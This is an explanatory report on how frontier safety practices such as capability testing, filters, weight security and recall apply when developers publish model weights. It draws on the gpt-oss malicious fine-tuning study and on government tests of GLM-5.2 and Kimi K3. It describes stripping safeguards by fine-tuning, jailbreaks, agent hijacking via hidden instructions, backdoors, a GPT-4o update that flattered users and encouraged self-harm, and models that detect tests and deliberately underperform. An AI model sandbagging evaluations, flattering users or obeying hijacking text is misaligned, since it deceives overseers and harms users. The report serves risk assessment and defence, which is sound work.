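# Which frontier safety practices transfer to developers who release model weights

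## What changes when a developer publishes the weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Their safety practices include testing for dangerous abilities, filtering inputs and outputs, watching for abuse, and withdrawing or repairing faulty models. Many of these practices depend on the company controlling the model after launch. Publishing the weights ends that control, so a developer who publishes them has to work out which practices still have any effect.

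"Open-weight" covers more models than "open source". According to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, an open-source release also includes the training data and code, so that other people can study or replicate the model. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) defines open source by four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share the system. Few releases meet that definition. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report from Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, includes the data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires. Misuse requires only the weights, so the missing data matters more to outside researchers who want to check what a model learned and from where.

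### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model is one that people can reach only through a service. A filter on the server may check a question before it reaches the model, a second filter may check the answer before it reaches the user, and the company can keep a record of the exchange under the customer's account. These protections, which run around the model, are called service-level safeguards. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that the company can limit how many requests a customer sends, block the customer at any time, and change the underlying model without notice.

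A user who downloads a model can run it on a machine of their choice. The machine receives the question and returns the answer, and nothing else happens unless the user sets it up. The user can disconnect the machine from the internet and keep working. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, and this takes far less data and computing than the original training did. They can then copy the result and give it to other people. Some hosted services sell fine-tuning too, but the company runs the training and can inspect the customer's data.

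Downloading a model is usually free, but running a large one costs money. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight high-end graphics processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of the servers. Renting the same hardware from a cloud company is often easier, and small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 could already run on a personal computer. Cost keeps casual users from running the strongest open models, but it is a much weaker barrier to a criminal group with a budget.

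Many people use open-weight models through cloud companies that host them, without downloading the weights. These companies can filter and monitor use like any other host, but a customer who dislikes the filters can run the same weights elsewhere.

### Who publishes strong models, and how far behind they are

Lambert's examples of open-weight publishers are Meta and four Chinese companies: Alibaba (the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). American companies have recently published more weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026.

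*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones, based on when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, 368.

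The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the gap at "less than one year" in February, but Raschka's series doesn't show it closing fast. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Ergo was 175. The lag at release has ranged from about two to six months, with no clear trend.

The lag between open and closed models also depends on the skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led the open models on cybersecurity and matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. On the length of task a model can complete, Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months. All these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Still, as a rough guide,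 when a closed model gains a dangerous ability and its developer adds safeguards, a downloadable model with a similar ability is probably months rather than years away.

### The case against open weights and the case for them

Open-weight models are hard to manage because people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

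Modification is the best documented of these. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of variants of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Cleverly worded prompts can get harmful answers from both open and closed models, and researchers have stripped safeguards from closed models through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. But someone who downloads the weights has more ways to get around the safeguards, and nobody can cut off their access.

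Besides letting misuse go undetected, the lack of oversight makes it hard for researchers to say how much harm or good an open-weight model causes, because nobody can count its users or list what they do with it. Open models also tend to pass through several people or organisations, often in different countries, and any of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden response to some trigger). The eventual user may not know who made which changes.

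Developers cannot recall published weights, and this matters as much for mistakes as for abuse. If a developer misses a fault, such as a tendency to encourage self-harm in users who talk about it, every existing copy of the model keeps that fault until the copy's owner chooses to replace it.

The benefits come from the same three properties. Researchers outside the companies can examine the model's internals, alter it and publish what they find. Casper and colleagues point to the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy, since sensitive data can stay on site, and stability, since a local copy stays the same until its owner changes it. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phone, without the signal a hosted service would need.

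Another argument for publishing weights is that it reduces concentration of power. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection writes that three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' use of AI through APIs. Customers of those three depend on the providers' prices and continued willingness to serve them. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, presents open weights as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That is surely too strong, but dissidents do have good reason to avoid a service that logs every question.

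The claim that open weights help defenders has less support. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says open models allow widespread red teaming, in which many people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws before someone malicious does. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that defenders gain more than attackers.

How the two sides balance is unsettled. In the August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the wide spread of open models as inevitable and calls for work on making society resilient to them. The spread of open models in general may well be inevitable, but that does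 not determine whether a particular developer should publish a particular model.

### The standard practices

The most convenient inventory of what frontier companies have promised is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an independent evaluator, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies and counted how many contained each element. The main practices are these:

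- Capability evaluations: the company tests whether a model could materially help with severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Nine policies set out when to test, and seven commit to drawing out the model's full ability.
- Thresholds: the company defines in advance the level of ability that calls for stronger protection (nine policies), and often the conditions for halting deployment (nine) or development (eight).
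- Deployment safeguards: the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests and puts filters around it. All twelve policies include measures of this general kind.
- Monitoring: the company watches how people use the model and looks for abuse.
- Access control: the company checks who its users are, closes abusive accounts and may reserve less restricted versions for people it has vetted.
- Weight security: the company protects the weights from thieves, including its own staff (eleven policies).
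- Incident response: the company patches, restricts or withdraws a model when something goes wrong.
- Outside review: the company lets external experts test the model or check its compliance. METR counts this under accountability, which also covers internal governance and appears in all twelve policies.

The policies cover monitoring, access control and incident response in their sections on deployment and accountability, and METR does not count them separately. Companies also revise their policies. METR surveyed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its index, *Published company policies*, now lists version 3.1.

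Of the five open-weight publishers that Lambert names, only Meta was among the twelve companies. OpenAI, Amazon and NVIDIA, also among the twelve, publish some weights, but the list mostly reflects the practices of companies that sell access. METR notes that deployment mitigations work only while the weights are securely in the developer's possession. Magic, a coding-model company, says the same about refusal training and output monitoring in its own policy.

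The practices also depend on one another. When a company finds in testing that a model has crossed a threshold, it responds with tighter filters and closer monitoring. A developer who publishes the weights can keep the same tests and thresholds but can't rely on that response. The remaining options are to change the model before release or to withhold the weights.

### Four things a practice can depend on

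To see what survives, ask of each practice which of these it needs:

- (a) only knowledge gained before release;
- (b) control of the server on which the model runs;
- (c) custody of the weights, meaning that nobody else has a copy;
- (d) the power to withdraw or update the model after release.

OpenAI's capability testing is an example of a practice that requires only knowledge of the model. Under its Preparedness Framework, testers try to approximate what an adversary could do with the model. They use a version that almost never refuses, give it the best available supporting tools, and fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release the weights. This happens before launch, and the findings remain true after the weights are published, but they become harder to act on. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use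 it. Any developer can test again in six months, but one that has published the weights can mostly just issue warnings about what it finds, while the developer of a hosted model can tighten its safeguards.

A developer can enforce an input filter only if it controls the server. If a customer of a hosted service asks how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the filter catches the question before it reaches the model. A developer can publish the same filter with the weights, but someone who downloads them to ask that question will not run it. The UK AI Security Institute still sees some value in releasing such tools, because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and because other companies can build them into products. Identity checks also work only where users have to go through the company to use the model.

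Weight security is the clearest example of a practice that depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR surveyed, aimed to protect the weights of its more dangerous models from hacktivists, organised criminals, terrorist groups and its own employees, among others. Publishing the weights gives all of them access. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability, but lets the company accept a lower level if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks.

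Developers also lose control over refusal training when they publish the weights. This is less obvious because they finish the training before release and its effects are stored in the weights. But those effects last only until someone retrains the model, and the developer can't prevent people who have copies from doing that.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to illustrate a developer's power to withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, OpenAI could have taken down its own download page and published a corrected model, but neither step would have removed the copies people already had. The UK AI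 Security Institute still thinks both steps are worth taking, since the first slows the spread and the second gives people a reason to switch.

Many practices need more than one of the four. Anthropic's policy asked the company to quickly fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. To do that, the company has to notice the jailbreak, usually by reading logs on its own server, and then change the model or the filters that everyone uses. After an open release, the developer might still learn of some jailbreaks from outside researchers, but a fix would reach only the users who chose to install it.

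## Testing for dangerous capabilities when users can retrain the model

Testing for dangerous capabilities happens before launch, so it carries over to open-weight releases better than most safety practices do. But the developer has to test retrained versions of the model, because those that users make may be far more dangerous than the original.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers start from a threat model, a description of who might do harm and where they would get stuck without help. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. Testers can't have novices build a weapon, so they look for harmless tasks that resemble the difficult steps. They give these tasks to human experts to get a baseline, and then to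 the model, with tools and prompts that bring out its best performance. Finally, someone has to judge whether the scores and other evidence put the model over the threshold.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one such test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with biology PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online. For each protocol, they wrote three questions in which a step goes wrong and the reader has to find the fault. Twelve other experts answered one question per protocol. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%, which OpenAI used as its indicative threshold for models.

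Low scores on tests like this are more informative than high ones. A model that can't find the mistake in a protocol probably can't guide a novice through a harder protocol, but a high score doesn't mean the model would be much help in the lab.

A low score can also mean only that the model refused to answer. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The released version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, scored zero because it refused. A version that OpenAI retrained for the study beat the experts. The study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), notes that other recent open releases had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe prompts. Refusal rates are useful for predicting what ordinary users will see, but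 they reveal very little about what someone prepared to retrain the model could get from it.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared the dangerous capabilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. The difference grew with model size, so testing the shipped version is most misleading for the largest models, where accurate results matter most.

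### The strongest version an attacker could make

For an open release, then, the developer wants to know the highest score that anyone could get out of the weights with the resources they have. As a formula:

*W*(*B*) = max { *S*(*m*) : cost(*m*) ≤ *B* }

Here *m* is any version of the model that someone can make from the published weights, and *S*(*m*) is its score on the test. Making *m* takes money, data and skill, and *B* is how much of each the attacker has. In a worst-case evaluation, the tester tries to estimate *W*(*B*) by making the model as capable of harm as possible and then testing the result.

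The unmodified weights count as one of the versions, even with a budget of zero, so *W*(*B*) can't be lower than the score in an unguarded test, which runs the model as a downloader would, without service-level safeguards. *W*(*B*) also can't fall as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still do everything that a smaller one allows.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer has set a threshold of 45% on some biology test and gets these scores for a single model:

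| Version tested | Score | Distance from the 45% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As shipped, behind the developer's filters | 20% | 25 points below |
| Unguarded | 35% | 10 points below |
| After hostile fine-tuning | 50% | 5 points above |

If the developer keeps the weights and doesn't sell fine-tuning, the first two rows apply. A careful developer would check both, because filters sometimes fail, but the model passes in each. If the developer publishes the weights, the third row applies, and the same model fails on the same questions with the same threshold.

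The verdict also depends on what the hostile fine-tuning cost, so a worst-case score means little unless the tester also reports the budget. If the fine-tuning took a few hundred dollars and some public data, the developer has no good argument for ignoring it. But if it took several million dollars and a team of specialists, the developer could argue that people with those resources have other ways to do harm.

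A developer has to decide what resources to assume users have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), distinguishes four kinds of actor. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have money, computing power and proprietary data comparable to those of an AI developer.

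Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result, after which ordinary users only have to download it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users will not have the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, but this is less reassuring when they can download a model without them. The budget to test against is therefore the largest one available to anyone who might share a retrained model, and the typical user's budget is mostly irrelevant.

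No tester can compute exactly the maximum capability an attacker could extract from a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive, because even a standard fine-tuning attack has many settings and the choice of data changes the outcome. Simulated tampering gives a lower bound on that maximum. A tester who has tried ten modifications knows that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst of the ten. Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as giving a tighter upper bound, meaning that it gets closer to the true maximum than ordinary testing does.

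### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The most detailed public attempt at a worst-case evaluation is the study by Wallace and colleagues. They use a method they call malicious fine-tuning, which means training a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. They imagine an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget (for example, seven figures in dollars). This attacker can do a lot of extra training on gpt-oss but lacks the expertise and computing power to build an equivalent model from scratch.

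The study covers biology and cybersecurity. It leaves out AI self-improvement, the third category OpenAI tracks, because the researchers thought that the model was far from High there and that a little more training would not change this. In both fields they relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while largely preserving general ability.

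#### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model to browse the web while reasoning, since earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing considerably improves scores on these tests. They also added specialist data, some of which a novice would have struggled to assemble. Part of the specialist data targeted debugging laboratory protocols, the skill on which early versions trailed the experts most.

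They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 trained not to refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get through jailbreaks.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
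| Long questions on biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | Below | About level | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Below | Above all three |

How models compare with experts on the tacit-knowledge test depends on the baseline. Taking the experts' most common answer to each question gives a score of 80%, while the 80th-percentile individual expert scored 63%. OpenAI reports that every model it tested scored above 63%.

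The accounts of the same test also differ on whether o3 outscored fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss scored one point higher, while the model card puts o3 ahead and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind. Some of the study's confidence intervals are several points wide, so neither figure is good evidence of a real difference between the models.

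SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The researchers also had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve the score on the tacit-knowledge test.

#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the training tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges whose difficulty was labeled high-school, university or unclassified, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They let the model browse the web but blocked sites that contained solutions.

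After the training, scores on the professional challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and ended three points below o3's. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps together, and without hints every model scored 0% on all of them.

Wallace and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why retraining helped less in cybersecurity than in biology. Much of the gain in biology had come from removing refusals and adding a browser, but gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most of the failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or dropping a promising approach too soon, and the model had already had extensive training in these general skills before release.

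Other methods of drawing out more ability added no more than four points. Repetition was the exception, at a price. The researchers modelled the chance of solving a challenge within *k* attempts as

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. (If attempts were independent, *α* would be 1.) Fitting this to their scores, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could perhaps afford that many failures. An attacker trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's live network probably could not.

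#### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning with the company's own training methods. Wallace and colleagues also considered marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

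The comparison with other open models is uneven because the researchers fine-tuned only their own. They compared an estimate of *W*(*B*) for gpt-oss with something closer to *W*(0) for the other models. This overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was, so it errs on the side of caution for a decision about gpt-oss. The worst case for the other three models also remained unknown, although all three were already public.

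A bigger weakness is that outsiders don't know which scores would count as High. METR (2025) reviewed the method and asked. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, and later that it registers internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. METR considered the ProtocolQA result especially important because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. The study shows that the fine-tuned model was generally weaker than o3, but readers can't tell how close either model was to High.

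### What has changed since August 2025

The results are now mainly of historical interest. o3 was a sensible baseline because it was strong but OpenAI had judged it below High in both fields. Even then, it wasn't OpenAI's most capable model in biology, as the company had started treating ChatGPT Agent as High the month before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family, including Luna, the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. By September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026).

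If a developer repeated the study today and found its fine-tuned model weaker than the best hosted model, it would learn almost nothing about whether the weights were safe to publish, because the hosted model may itself be well over the threshold and depend on safeguards that someone running downloaded weights can leave out.

Open models are also catching up with the levels that OpenAI now treats as High. If Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag still holds, open-weight models will match GPT-5.6 on cybersecurity in early 2027. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites July 2026 tests in which the UK AI Security Institute found signs of a narrower gap, along with much lower advertised prices for running some open models on simulated attacks. Actual costs may differ. But if prices fall, a fixed budget buys more attempts, so the worst case for a published model can get worse even if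 nobody changes the weights.

The method has held up better than the results, but few developers have adopted it. In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss was still the only frontier open-weight model with published pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. At least one more company has since done such tests. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning variants of its Inkling models to check what an attacker could do.

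Worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning has more support in published work than in practice. The UK AI Security Institute calls it a crucial step for open releases. Tse and colleagues call it necessary, which carries some weight because Z.AI publishes some of the strongest open models.

### What a worst-case test can miss

The gpt-oss researchers used little more than a browser and a terminal. They acknowledge that other studies have got better results with software that keeps track of a long task and hands parts of it to separate copies of the model. People keep improving such software after a model's release, and the improvements work with old weights. A test can't include tools written after it was run, yet for an open model it has to remain valid for years.

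An attacker can also combine models. They might merge an open model with another, train it on a stronger model's answers, or use a hosted model for the innocent-looking parts of a job and the open one for the parts the hosted model would refuse. Testing each model alone will miss what they can do together. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that researchers studying tampering have concentrated on fine-tuning and have studied these other methods much less.

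Some attackers will have more resources than testers assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the new weights, which other people develop further. OpenAI's threat model excluded this case, but it doesn't seem far-fetched, and the start-up need not intend any harm.

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker's computing budget is also seven figures, so the claim that the attacker couldn't have trained such a model from scratch seems to rest largely on an assumed lack of expertise. That assumption is reasonable for most criminals but not for states. Wallace and colleagues add that an attacker might gain something by training the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, but they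 did not try this.

Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that deliberately does badly when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Hostile fine-tuning should partly correct for this, because training that rewards success on a task also trains away deliberate failure on it. It is much less clear how far this correction extends to tasks outside the training set.

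These tests also measure only what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. They don't show whether it would behave harmfully on its own, which could differ between the released version and a retrained one. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they argue, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They may be right about how often such behaviour occurs, but the developer of an open model is much less able to correct it after release, which seems like a good reason to test for it beforehand.

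*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists rigorously estimating worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. The gaps above suggest why it remains unsolved. A developer can narrow some of them by spending more, but it has to guess what tools will exist in the future.

### Safety margins

If a test gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case could be, the developer needs a margin between the measured score and the threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They don't say how much lower, and nobody seems to have a good method for working it out.

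The margin should be at least as wide as the noise in the test, which was several points in the gpt-oss study. It should be wider if the score was still rising when the testers stopped. A developer can check this by running the test with different amounts of compute. If ten times the compute adds one point, the worst case is probably not far above the measured score, but if it adds eight, the test stopped too early. The margin should also allow for a few years of better tools, since copies of the model will still exist.

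In the invented example, suppose the hostile fine-tuning had produced a score of 42% instead of 50%. The model would pass against a threshold of 45%, but it would fail if a five-point margin lowered that threshold to 40%.

A wide margin will hold back models that would have done more good than harm. Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds might rise over time as defences improve, for instance if companies that make DNA to order screen their orders properly. This makes sense in principle, but the developer would need evidence that defences had improved in the places where people would use the model.

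### Can smaller developers afford it?

An obvious objection is that most developers who publish weights have few of the resources OpenAI had, such as its own training methods, private test questions, specialist data and access to biologists. Requiring a full worst-case evaluation before publication could limit open release to the largest companies. That would undermine one of the main arguments for open weights, that they spread power more widely.

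The objection is strong against copying the gpt-oss study in full, but much weaker against a basic version. On the rough figures above, a developer that spent as much as the imagined attacker could might pay as much for the full test as for the model. (OpenAI hasn't said what its own tests cost.) Removing a model's refusals and running existing tests on the result is far cheaper than trying to make it expert in biology, and Dombrowski and colleagues have openly published their toolkit for measuring the difference that removing refusals makes. A small developer could do this and add a wider margin for the fine-tuning it couldn't afford. In the invented example, a developer who knew only the unguarded score of 35% would need to allow for a gain of at least ten points from hostile fine-tuning. With a margin that large, it should either pay for the fine-tuning test or find someone who will.

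Tse and colleagues would also match the amount of testing to the model's capability. Releases more capable than the best hosted models would get the most intensive testing, those level with them would get standardised tests, and those well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. This spares most small developers the heavier testing and is probably about right for now.

The standard "well below the frontier" shifts as the best models improve. When the best hosted models were below High, anything much weaker was fairly safe by default. Now that OpenAI treats even its cheapest GPT-5.6 model as High, a model can be far behind the frontier and still reach High. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even small open models might do so if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer deciding how much testing its model needs would do better to compare it with a fixed level of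 capability than with the leading companies' latest models.

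## Independent testing before and after publication

A company that tests its own model usually also wants to release it, which is a good reason for someone else to test it too. Open weights make this much easier because outside testers don't need the company's permission, and several groups can check one another's results on exactly the same model. But tests of published weights usually come too late to affect who gets them, whereas an outside test of a hosted model can lead the company to change the model for everyone.

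### What testers gain from having the weights

People who test a hosted model depend on the company that runs it, which can close an account for asking dangerous questions or replace the model halfway through a study. Unless they have special access, they also measure the model and its filters together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had such access when it compared American hosted models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the agency measured the American models' abilities on versions with the service-level safeguards switched off. The public can't get these versions.

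Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July.

When evaluators run a model themselves, a mistake in the setup can make a strong model look weak. CAISI used a compressed version of the weights because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its customers. It also checked that it could reproduce two of the scores Z.ai had reported. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially tests of safeguards.

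In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI still offered only as a hosted model. The hosting setup limited them to a selection of their tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), so their overall rating of K3's cyber ability rested on one benchmark and had a wider margin of error than the ratings of other models. AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were released.

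Some research can't be done without the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says this includes some work by the institute's own Model Transparency team. Published weights also let another group repeat a study on the same model years later.

So far, the two governments' testers have published little that takes advantage of this. CAISI left every model's in-weight safeguards in place, and AISI made no special effort to draw out more ability. These were unguarded tests rather than worst-case evaluations, so the results are lower bounds on what the models can do. Removing refusals would probably have added little to GLM-5.2's scores on building cyberattacks, since the model didn't refuse those tasks, but further training might have added more.

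The gap is larger in biology. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. AISI's study covers only cybersecurity, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The hardest cyber test in CAISI's assessment is ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. The model earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target machine. The score is the percentage of available milestones the model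 reaches.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

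GLM-5.2 kept up on science questions but fell well behind on long technical tasks. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself and that had not leaked into training data. A developer can't easily provide this kind of check on its own claims, because readers can't tell what was in the model's training data.

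CAISI compares models across tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the agency's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, and the cybersecurity ability of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

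GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document so that a model working for someone else carries out the attacker's task. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted attacks that an automated system kept refining, and did so for longer than other open models but not as long as closed American ones. Resistance to hijacking is more likely than refusals to survive an open release, because the person running the model benefits from it and has no reason to remove it.

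UK AISI / CAISI give Kimi K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own assessment had GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so a difference of two or three points between separate reports shouldn't be given much weight. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20.

The testers also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven of theirs.

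With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker may need only one success. If the true rate were 10%, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one. AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost $46. If K3 costs about the same, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000.

A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network.

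### How long defenders have

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones on cybersecurity. For each open model, AISI found a closed model with a similar score and counted the months between the two release dates. On 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to problems for people with over ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

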